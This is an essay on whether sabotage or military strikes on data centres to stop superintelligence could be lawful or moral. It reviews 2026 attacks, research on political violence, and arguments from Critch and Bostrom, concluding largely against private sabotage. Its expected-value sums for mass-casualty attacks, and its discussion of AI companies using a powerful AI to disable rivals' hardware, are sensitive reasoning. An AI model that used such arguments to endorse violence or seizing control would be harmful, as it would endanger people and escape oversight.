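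The UN Security Council could authorise a strike on a country that refused to stop building superintelligence. But its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto its decisions, so either of the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, could block a strike on itself.

That leaves self-defence, on which the draft ban relies. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a country may also strike just before an attack, but usually only if the need to act is immediate and overwhelming, and leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. This test comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the steamer *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in 1837. Far fewer governments accept a right to remove a danger that may appear years later. The Security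 Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

A training run fits the strict test badly. The danger might be months or years away, and experts disagree about whether it exists. If a superintelligence did kill everyone, it would most likely do so against the wishes of the country that built it, which makes it hard to call the accident an armed attack by that country. According to the draft, AI moves too fast for the old test, because a government that waited until the danger was unmistakable would act too late. Governments have made similar arguments about nuclear and biological weapons. If other states accepted this reasoning, any of them could bomb a neighbour over a technology it feared, restrained only by its own judgement.

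The draft ban also couldn't make an illegal strike legal by permitting it. A treaty can't impose duties on a country that hasn't agreed to it, and where a treaty conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. The members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression would bind only the members. A country that had signed the ban might have consented in advance to an attack on its own data centres, but lawyers disagree about whether a government can give such consent or later withdraw it.

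A separate body of law governs how countries fight, whoever started the war. Armies may attack only military objectives. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines these as things that make an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. It classes everything else as civilian. Even when a target is lawful, armies must take precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military gain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but most governments regard these rules as binding on everybody.

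A data centre can be both civilian and military, because many customers share the same building. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a contractor for the US Air Force, said the United States keeps its more sensitive military work in facilities on its own soil. He said the strikes might still have affected contractors' data and other material that the armed forces were not using in operations. If he is right, the military gain was probably small. But banks and payment companies across the Gulf lost services that the public depended on. To judge the attack, a court would need to know what was on those computers and what Iran had good reason to believe.

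The rules of war would give a government little legal basis for destroying a data centre to stop superintelligence. Whether a building is a lawful target depends on what it contributes to the enemy's military action, not on how dangerous its AI may become. A data centre training the world's most powerful AI for a private company would still be a civilian object if it had no military use or purpose. Running an army's logistics, by contrast, might make even a data centre with ordinary computers a lawful target.

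## Sabotage by individuals and groups

Individuals and groups lack a state's legal authority and weapons, but in 2026 a few attacked people and equipment connected with AI. A left-wing group claimed an arson attack that blacked out part of Berlin, someone shot at a councillor's house in Indianapolis, and a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Investigators have reported a suspect's fear of human extinction only in the OpenAI case. There is no sign that any of these attacks slowed AI development.

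### Why a thought experiment worries people

Most people who discuss destroying computers to stop AI have no intention of doing it, but security services, AI companies and AI safety campaigners worry about the rare reader who takes the discussion as permission. If a million people read an argument for sabotage, it takes only one of them acting on it to cause an attack. When many people could each act alone, the one who does is likely to be someone who overestimates the benefit, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

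*Beyond Misuse* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US Army's academy, separates the fear of extinction from other grievances against AI. Someone who fears extinction is reacting to a prediction rather than to something that has already happened, such as losing a job to a machine. According to the article, that fear leads to violence only if the person finds the prediction credible and believes that lawful ways of stopping AI have failed.

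This is awkward for campaigners, who often say both that AI could kill everyone and that governments are doing far too little about it. They can't drop the first claim if they believe it, but they can avoid telling people that lawful action is hopeless, especially when some of it is working.

### The Berlin blackout

On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed power cables in south-west Berlin and cut off about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. The grid company reconnected roughly 10,000 of the households within a day, but most of the others had no power until 7 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*. The blackout was reportedly the city's longest since the Second World War. Temperatures were around freezing, and the authorities evacuated care homes, closed schools and housed some residents in gyms, according to Aktuálně.cz's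 *Berlín útok podcenil* (2026).

The Volcano Group, which has claimed attacks on German infrastructure since 2011, said it was responsible. Its letter blamed the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" technologies such as AI for wrecking the environment. The group also said it had targeted the fossil fuel industry and had not set out to cause a blackout, according to hirado.hu's *Továbbra sincs áram több tízezer háztartásban a német fővárosban* (2026). Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, considered the letter authentic but said the attackers had knowingly accepted that people would be harmed.

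The sabotage hurt residents who had no control over AI companies, whatever the group intended. About 100,000 of them lost power in midwinter, when a long outage can kill. Most homes lacked the emergency generators that hospitals had.

German federal prosecutors took over the case within days as a terrorism investigation. Six months after the attack, police had followed up hundreds of tips without a breakthrough (Koch-Klaucke, 2026, *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin*). A few days later, Mandurino (2026) reported in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* that investigators had apparently identified suspects.

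### Attacks and threats in the United States

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were inside but were not hurt. The attacker left a note that read "No Data Centers" (Angelo, 2026, *A councilmember backed a data center project*). Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for the $500 million project, which residents opposed because of pollution and its use of water and power.

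Four days after the shooting, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, setting a gate on fire. The authorities say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt at either place. Court filings describe writings in which he warned of human extinction and threatened AI executives.

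This suspect's reported motive comes closest to the fear that superintelligence will kill everyone, but it may not fully explain what he did. After a hearing in May, his lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis and had publicly campaigned for peaceful measures, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He has denied the state charges, which include attempted murder and carry sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

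In June, a 23-year-old man allegedly tried to blow up an electricity substation that serves data centres in Mesa, Arizona. He burned himself and called the emergency services. KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026) reports $150,000 in damage and a trial date of 10 March. It gives no motive, so the case may be unrelated to opposition to AI.

Threats are far more common than attacks. According to a CNN investigation summarised in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, police in dozens of US communities received more than 100 calls about threats connected with data centres in a single year. Hardly any led to violence. In Manassas, Virginia, workers fled a construction site after a false bomb threat. In Illinois, a man faces criminal charges after suggesting on Facebook that people start shooting those involved in a data centre. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests,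 reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) also describes arrests of residents at public meetings, which shouldn't be counted as political violence without evidence of a threat or an assault.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, classifies the attacks on Gibson's and Altman's homes as terrorism. It found no link between the two attacks and no sign of a coordinated campaign, according to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Neither attack killed anyone, and the police had not arrested anyone for the Indianapolis shooting by the time of the study.

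### The physical damage is tiny

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or about $32,000 a second. At that rate, the $150,000 of damage in Mesa equals less than five seconds of spending, and the whole $500 million project in Indianapolis equals about four and a half hours.

A private group would need to do vastly more damage to delay AI directly. On the simple model of chip growth, in which the stock doubles every nine months, destroying 1% of the world's AI chips would set the stock back by

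9 × log₂(1 / 0.99) ≈ 0.13 months,

or about four days. The delay would then shrink as factories replaced the chips. At the end of 2025, 1% of the chips sold so far was the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, worth more than $6 billion at that year's prices. The loss might badly hurt one company without making much difference to the world's progress.

An attacker might instead hope to frighten people into stopping work on advanced AI. Whether this works depends on politics, and political scientists have studied how often groups achieve their goals through violence.

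### Does political violence work?

In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. He judged that they had achieved three of their 42 stated policy goals, or 7%. The successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked military targets, while groups that mostly attacked civilians consistently failed. Abrahms thinks this is because people infer a group's aims from the harm it does. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their society and sees no point in making concessions.

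His list is biased because it would not include groups that had already won or disbanded before the United States drew it up. Counting only final goals also leaves out smaller gains, such as getting a government to negotiate. Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) found that governments in African civil wars were more likely to negotiate with rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks. But Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) found that rebels who used terrorism were less likely to win their civil wars, although those wars tended to last longer.

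In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the mainly non-violent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Their main explanation is that many more people will join a peaceful campaign, including people whose cooperation the government needs, such as officials and soldiers.

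Critics object that people may turn to violence where any campaign would probably fail, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to allow for this by comparing campaigns under similar governments, but they couldn't measure everything that makes a campaign likely to fail. Deciding which campaigns count as non-violent is also hard, since many peaceful movements include some rioters. Non-violence has also become less successful. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of non-violent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8% of violent ones.

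None of these studies is about stopping a technology, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to AI. Abrahms studied organisations that lasted for years and could promise to stop if their demands were met. A lone attacker can't credibly promise that other people will stop, so a company or government would gain little by giving in. The finding about participation applies better to AI. In a September CNN poll that ynet cites, nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about the growth in data centres. A peaceful campaign could recruit many of those people, but few of them would join one that shot at houses.

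The best historical example for someone who favours sabotage is probably the Swing Riots of 1830, when English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. *Beyond Misuse* cites research finding that the riots delayed the spread of these machines in the affected counties. But the workers could see the machines that threatened their jobs, and farmers could go back to hiring people to thresh by hand. An AI company whose data centre burned down would have a strong incentive to use another one. Courts also punished the rioters severely, having 19 people hanged and sentencing about 500 to transportation overseas.

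Radical tactics can help moderates in the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using online experiments about animal rights and climate change. People who read about a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction supported a moderate group more, because it seemed reasonable by comparison. However, the groups were imaginary and participants could easily tell them apart, while after a real attack opponents have an interest in blurring the difference.

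Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found from voting data that peaceful civil rights protests in the 1960s increased support for the Democrats among white voters nearby, while violent protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. The dispute was very different, but the finding suggests that a movement that needs new laws should worry about how violence affects undecided voters.

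Opponents of data centres have won some local fights without violence. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every council member who had approved a $6 billion data centre, according to *Public opposition to construction of new data centers in the U.S*. Boulder City, Nevada, postponed a hearing on another data centre after residents objected. Developers may just build in another town instead, but they would do the same after successful sabotage, and voters can also demand national rules.

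### How others respond

Violence gives governments a reason to watch AI's critics more closely. US agencies have begun looking for signs of "anti-tech extremism", according to documents obtained by WIRED and described in Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’*. Critics of this effort fear it could lead to surveillance and criminal charges for peaceful opponents of AI. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported that Anthropic was also building a system to track anti-AI activism (*Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*).

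Some of this monitoring is reasonable, because police need to find people who plan attacks. It is also difficult, because an attacker may be an angry resident with no group, funding network or clear ideology for investigators to trace, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. But if agencies watch everyone who opposes data centres, they could help to create the problem they fear. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns in *A Silent Escalation* (2026) that treating legitimate concerns as security threats strengthens the most radical factions. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) recommends improving democracy to reduce the violence.

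An attack can also make people more sympathetic to its target. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that hours after the firebombing, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping to discourage another attack. But Lubrano describes online comments that cheered the attacker on. In a poll taken after the health insurance executive Brian Thompson was killed in 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Such approval might encourage imitators, but it doesn't show that the violence would persuade a government to restrict AI.

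Sabotage would do more lasting harm to efforts to control AI by increasing secrecy. After the Berlin arson, a leader of Germany's main industry association called for a review of transparency rules to keep sensitive information about infrastructure from attackers. Berlin's energy senator, Franziska Giffey, also said policymakers would have to put security ahead of transparency. If AI companies made the same argument, they could keep more information about their data centres from the public. Inspectors might still get access, but journalists and independent researchers would find it harder to check what companies were building.

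Violent attacks also bring blame on lawful critics of AI who had no part in them. After the attack on Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The Daily Wire's *A.I. Doomers Turn Murderous* opens with the Indianapolis shooting and then blames activists who call AI a threat to civilisation. But the note at Gibson's door mentioned only data centres, and nobody has established that the shooter feared superintelligence. Politicians who want to ignore warnings about AI can now treat the people who give them as dangerous.

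### What the campaigners say

PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, requires its protests to be peaceful and lawful. It said the suspect in the Altman case had no role in the organisation. He had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted around 34 messages, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). PauseAI said none explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, also condemned the attack.

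Stop AI goes further than PauseAI by practising civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest, but the group's rules forbid violence. In November 2025, Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group alerted the police, and OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices, WIRED reported. Members may still violate the ban on violence, but it gave the others a clear reason to cut ties with him and warn people.

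Yudkowsky's position is easier to misread, because he has called on governments to bomb data centres that break an international ban. He distinguishes force that governments use openly to uphold a law from violence that individuals choose for themselves, which he rejects. One of his reasons is that if an individual attacked one company, others would continue, whereas a treaty between the leading powers could stop them all. He also argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that people easily convince themselves that breaking moral rules serves the greater good, and should distrust that conclusion when they reach it.

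He would accept a risk of nuclear war but not a single act of arson, which may seem strange even to someone who shares his fears. The difference makes sense if the treaty has a real chance of preventing extinction and the arson has almost none, especially if the arson would lose campaigners the public support they need to get the treaty.

### Property damage in other causes

Some serious writers defend sabotage for other causes. Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, does so in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), a political argument despite its title. He thinks the climate movement has waited long enough for governments to act, and that activists should be willing to damage equipment that burns fossil fuels while taking care not to hurt people. He hopes this would make new fossil fuel projects a bad investment and push governments to ban them.

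Malm also thinks admirers of non-violence misremember history. British suffragettes smashed windows and burned buildings. The African National Congress turned to sabotage in 1961, after the South African government banned it and police killed protesters at Sharpeville. Malm argues that peaceful campaigners often gained from having more militant allies, because governments preferred to deal with the moderates.

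Critics reply that these movements also had enormous peaceful support, so it is hard to tell how much the sabotage contributed. They add that the residents of Festus could vote out their council, an option black South Africans did not have with their government. Malm answers that voting has not been enough to stop climate change. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could say the same about AI, and would have even less time to wait for elections.

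The comparison with climate sabotage also fails because climate change is already doing measurable harm, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will cause extinction at all. Damaging a coal plant could reduce emissions a little even if every other plant kept running, but damaging one data centre might do nothing to prevent superintelligence, which another developer could build a few days later.

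Malm's requirement that sabotage not harm people is also hard to meet when the target is AI. The Volcano Group said it was attacking an industry, but its attack left elderly people on camp beds in gyms. A data centre fire could injure staff or firefighters, and the building might hold hospital records as well as AI models. Someone could therefore consistently accept Malm's argument about pipelines and reject sabotage against AI.

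## The moral arguments

The strongest moral case for destroying computers to stop AI is a short sum. About eight billion people are alive. If advanced AI might kill all of them, an act that lowered the chance of this by one percentage point would save

8,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 80 million lives

in expectation, which means on average if people could repeat the same gamble many times. An attack that killed a million people to achieve this would still come out 79 million lives ahead.

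The calculation doesn't depend on AI being likely to cause extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 5% and thinks an attack would remove a fifth of that risk gets the same 80 million. Counting people who might live in later centuries makes the total far larger. Refusing to do the calculation is still a choice, since doing nothing could leave eight billion people to die.

### A number nobody can measure

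Let Δ be how much the act lowers the chance of extinction, and D the number of people it kills. The act saves lives on average only if 8 billion × Δ is greater than D. The table shows how large Δ would have to be for each death toll. The first death toll is invented, and the others are the rough estimates given earlier for long power failures and a collapse of industry.

| Event | Deaths | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
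|---|---|---|
| A small attack | 5 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| Three months without power for about 5 million Americans | 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Three months without power for the whole United States | 300,000 | 1 in 27,000 |
| A collapse that kills one person in twenty worldwide | 400 million | 1 in 20 |

Most of these thresholds are so small that the calculation is nearly useless, even though a low threshold might seem to help the case for destruction. Nobody can tell whether burning down one building would change the chance of extinction by one in a billion, or in which direction. Anyone who accepts five deaths based on such a guess could justify almost any attack in the same way.

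Whether a delay raises or lowers the risk of extinction matters even more than by how much. Suppose someone thinks a delay has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point and a 49% chance of raising it by one point. On average the risk falls by 0.02 points, which is equivalent to saving 1.6 million lives. If the two chances are reversed, the same delay leads to an average loss of 1.6 million lives, in addition to anyone the attack kills.

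No evidence could distinguish 51% from 49% here. A delay might give governments time to agree on rules, or it might start a more secretive race. A delay that set back some countries more than others could also make preventive war more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list such a war among the catastrophic risks from AI.

Someone who favours destruction can fairly reply that every large decision has uncertain effects and that people should act on their best guess. But raising that guess from 51% to 70% increases the average gain from 1.6 million lives to 32 million, and the person who chose 70% has no better evidence than the one who chose 51%.

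A delay would also postpone whatever good AI might do. Supporters of racing to build advanced AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them, expect it to cure diseases and counteract ageing if people can control it. About 60 million people die each year. If such an AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 30-month delay would result in 15 million deaths that it could have prevented. These benefits are just as speculative as the danger of extinction, but anyone who takes that danger into account should take them into account too.

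### Hoping for a disaster

The Manifold user who wished for a solar storm did nothing to bring one about. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, have little reason to object to a private wish unless it changes what someone does. Other philosophers think that what a person is glad about also matters. Most of us would think less of someone who cheered at a stranger's death, even if nobody heard.

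Hoping that AI development stops is different from hoping that people die. Someone who wants a storm to shut down data centres may still think the deaths it caused would be terrible. One test is whether they would be at least as pleased if governments agreed to halt development and nobody was hurt.

Anyone who wants a solar storm on balance must believe that it would leave people better off. The evidence is against this, because a storm would probably leave most AI chips intact, while a long blackout would kill people who depend on electricity. Hoping for a storm is therefore more likely to reflect a mistake about its effects than a moral failing.

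Voicing the hope that computing infrastructure will be destroyed can itself do harm. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes people at gatherings who said that an AI company should "melt all the chip fabs" (chip factories) as soon as it had AGI. When pressed, some said they didn't mean it, but Critch had also met at least a dozen people who did mean such things. He wants people to joke about this less, because listeners who can't tell that a speaker is exaggerating may be badly frightened.

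### Leaving the grid unprotected

Many philosophers agree that allowing harm is usually less bad than doing it, but it isn't always obvious which of the two someone has done. For example, someone might campaign against strengthening the power grid in the hope that a solar storm will slow AI. If a storm then kills people, the campaigner can say that the Sun killed them, but the campaigner also took action that may have left the grid more vulnerable.

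In *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing of Aid* (1993), Jeff McMahan imagines a man jumping from a burning building towards a safety net. McMahan thinks that the firefighter who put the net there lets the man die if he moves it to catch two other people, but that an enemy who drags the firefighter's net away kills the man. On this view, whether removing protection counts as killing depends partly on who provided it and whether it was already in place.

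A citizen who doesn't bother to support a law on grid safety has at most failed to offer a net. A campaigner who persuades a regulator to remove a working safeguard is much more like the enemy who takes the net away, because other people had provided that protection and the public was relying on it. Blocking a safeguard that engineers were about to install falls between the two.

Consequentialists also have little reason to oppose protecting the grid. If a storm expected once in 250 years would kill 5,000 Americans, preventing those deaths would save about 20 lives a year on average. Someone could claim that a fragile grid lowers the yearly risk of extinction by more than one in 400 million, which would outweigh those 20 lives. Nobody can disprove this, but a fragile grid might also raise the risk by just as much. Since the effect on extinction risk could go either way, while the benefit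 of preventing storm deaths is reasonably clear, it makes sense to go by that benefit and protect the grid.

### Causing one

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot compared two cases in which saving five people would kill one. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can steer it away from five workers and onto a track where it will kill one. In the second, hospital staff can save five patients by making a gas, but the fumes will kill another patient whom they can't move. Most people think the driver may steer away but the staff may not make the gas, even though the numbers are the same and nobody wants the patient dead.

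Foot's explanation is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The driver will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill as few people as possible. The hospital would harm one person to help five. Someone who blacked out a city to stop AI would be in the hospital's position, because they would be creating a new danger to stop one that comes from other people's AI.

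James Rachels argued in 1975 that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself. He imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and watches. The second man seems just as bad. Defenders of Foot's view can accept this and still think the difference matters in other cases. Rachels's two men both want the boy dead, whereas the hospital staff want to save as many patients as they can.

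A separate objection comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a heavy man stands on a footbridge above the tram line, and pushing him off would stop the tram and save five people. Most people think pushing him would be wrong, and one explanation is that it would use him merely as a means of stopping the tram.

The objection that an attack uses its victims as a means applies to some attacks on computing more than others. If a fire at a data centre killed a guard, the attacker would not have used the guard as a means, because the death would do nothing to stop AI. An attack meant to frighten AI researchers into quitting would use its victims, because it works through the fear that their suffering causes. A plan to delay AI for decades by wrecking industry would also, in a way, use its victims, because it would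 succeed only if people stayed too poor and hungry to rebuild.

The best reply to both objections is that the victims are in danger from AI too. Foot's hospital patient would have lived if the staff had done nothing, but everyone would die in an extinction. Suppose a disaster would kill 5% of people and lower the chance of extinction by ten percentage points. If everyone faced the same risk, each person's chance of dying would fall by at least five points. Even someone who cared only about their own survival might agree to the disaster.

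In practice, some people would face more risk than others. Someone on a home ventilator might be almost certain to die in a long blackout, while a healthy farmer might be fairly safe. Many people would also reject the ten-point estimate, and the attacker would not have asked any of them. People who might have agreed if they had shared the attacker's beliefs have still not consented.

Few opponents of consequentialism think the rule against harming people has no exceptions. Many accept that harming someone is permissible when enough lives are at stake, a position called threshold deontology. They would probably allow killing one innocent person if it were certain to prevent human extinction. Unlike consequentialists, they require the benefit to be far larger than the harm, and they usually also require strong evidence that the act would work.

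### The tests for a lesser evil

Courts have had to decide when someone may break a law to prevent something worse. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters who had disrupted a tax office over American policy in El Salvador argued that they had acted from necessity. The appeals court rejected this defence, which it said requires that defendants chose the lesser evil, faced an imminent harm, reasonably expected their act to prevent it, and had no lawful alternative. Necessity is even harder to plead after a killing. In 1884 an English court rejected it as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy.

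These conditions are useful in ethics too, whatever a court would decide about AI. Imminence matters because people who still have time may learn more or find a better remedy. An AI that had already escaped and was attacking people would clearly be an imminent threat, but a training run fits this condition as badly as it fits the law of self-defence. The fear of acting too late is a reason to act early, but justifying early violence would take much more.

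Private sabotage most clearly fails the test of likely success. On the simple model of chip growth, destroying 1% of the world's AI chips would delay AI by about four days. A government could do far more damage, but its rivals might respond by hiding their computers or going to war. A nuclear pulse might not destroy the chips at all.

Proportion depends on Δ, so repeating the calculation cannot show that an attack is proportionate. A more cautious test is whether the attack would still be justified if its estimated benefit were a hundred times too high. An attack estimated to save 80 million lives would then save 800,000. A blackout that killed 300,000 people might narrowly pass this test, but a collapse that killed 400 million would fail even on the original estimate.

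Finally, there must be no less harmful alternative. People who wanted to slow AI had several in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, called for a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training, and governments held talks about AI. These measures were limited. The letter was not binding, and the companies could resume training when they chose, while their competitors could keep training in the meantime. The talks could also go on for years without producing an enforceable agreement.

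Someone who favours destruction might therefore say that these alternatives have failed, but destruction might achieve only a few days' delay. Even a small chance that talks would lead to an enforceable treaty could be worth more than that, and talks don't kill anyone. The secrecy that tends to follow attacks could also weaken the alternatives further.

### One mistaken group is enough

Suppose 20 separate groups each consider an act that would in fact do more harm than good. They all mean well, and each has only a 5% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

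1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

This is the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares it to an auction, in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, whoever acts alone tends to be the one who most overestimated the value of acting, even if nobody is selfish or careless.

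Greater care would only partly reduce the risk. If each group's chance of error fell to 1%, the chance that at least one of the 20 acted would still be 18%, and with 200 such groups it would be 87%. These figures assume that the groups err independently, but people who fear AI often read the same essays, so their errors are not independent. If all 20 groups always made the same mistakes, the chance would be only 5%, but all of them would act when they were wrong.

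One of the paper's real examples comes from 1859, the year of the Carrington storm, when a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to strip huge areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position hold back enough to cancel the effect, by sharing their evidence, taking a vote or obeying existing laws. Someone who can't consult anyone should imagine being the most optimistic of all those able to act, and ask whether the act would still look good. In one of the paper's models, people's estimates of the act's value are typically wrong by about one unit. A person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. If two people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four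 are, above 1.

Would-be saboteurs would find this advice hard to follow. They have to plan in secret, so they can't test their reasoning on people who disagree. A vote among those able to carry out an attack would also leave out nearly everyone it might hurt. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest there may be moral grounds for including everyone an act would affect.

Their advice could also prevent useful acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a rule of conformity might not have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone rebels better than the failures, and suggest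 that earlier societies may have been too obedient, so that some rashness was useful.

Ellsberg's case gives little support to sabotage, because he gave the public information and let the public decide what to do, whereas someone who destroyed a power grid would make that decision for everybody.

AI developers face the same curse. If 20 companies could each build a superintelligence that would kill everyone, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance of disaster would again be 64%. This is a strong argument for taking the decision away from individual companies, but not for giving it to individual saboteurs.

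### Planning to act alone

Planning a drastic act can do damage long before anyone carries it out. Critch makes this argument about AI companies that might use a powerful AI to shut down all their rivals by force. Such a company would need employees willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would stop trusting it, and its own staff might suspect each other. Rivals that learned of the plan would fear for their property and safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

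Critch shares the fear that AI could cause extinction, but he doesn't accept that the first company with a safe AI must therefore destroy everyone else's hardware. He says the company could instead demonstrate its systems' abilities to outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. He thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but he opposes AI companies planning to do this themselves.

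Critch's critics doubt that regulation would come. One commenter under *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* points to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The world hasn't banned it, even though scientists have shown that it is frightening and people have plenty of ideas for regulating it. The danger from AI is harder to see, and there is far more money in AI. The commenter thinks a company acting alone would be many times more likely to succeed than an attempt to get governments to act together, even allowing for the distrust Critch describes.

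Another commenter argues that the day after, every government would regard the company as an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. To prevent that, the company would need an AI able to defeat every army, and would then more or less have to govern the planet. Making an AI that could do all this safely might be no easier than solving the alignment problem completely.

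In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many countries and companies each make part of the change. They might, for example, build a worldwide system that detects rogue AI and shuts down the equipment it runs on. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the system, and what would happen to countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. These are good questions, but he would need to answer similar ones about the world after a company had burned all the GPUs.

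This debate is about companies with a powerful AI that obeys them. The case for acting alone is much weaker for people who don't have such an AI. They could create all the fear and distrust that Critch describes without being able to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

### The argument for extreme prevention

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first changes in some basic ways.

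Bostrom describes three features of today's world that would leave it exposed. Governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems when their vital security interests conflict. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He thinks AI is one of several technologies that might give countries a strong incentive to strike first.

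Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing and strong global government would protect the world against most black balls. As an illustration, he describes a society in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. It would take years to build, so a government that waited until it could see the danger might act too late.

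Bostrom's argument that such drastic measures could be justified gives little support to destroying computers. He points out that people can't un-invent things, and destroying chips would leave the knowledge of how to make them. He counts a disaster as devastating if it is at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or more than halving the world economy for over a decade. An industrial collapse long enough to delay AI by decades could well meet that definition. Someone who tried to cause one would be among the people his system of policing is supposed to stop.

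Bostrom's argument is more useful to those who want governments to enforce a ban on superintelligence. He writes that, considering his hypothesis alone, one dominant superpower could protect the world by imposing safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. But he offers this as one consideration among many and does not say whether the world should move in that direction. He also acknowledges that surveillance could help despots and that a bad group that captured a world government might never lose power.

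Critics think Bostrom gives these dangers too little weight. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a forum post whose writer claims little confidence in it, rejects worldwide surveillance for now because it could make permanent totalitarian rule more likely. Bostrom answers that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. That is possible, but if a worse government came to power, it would inherit the careful system.

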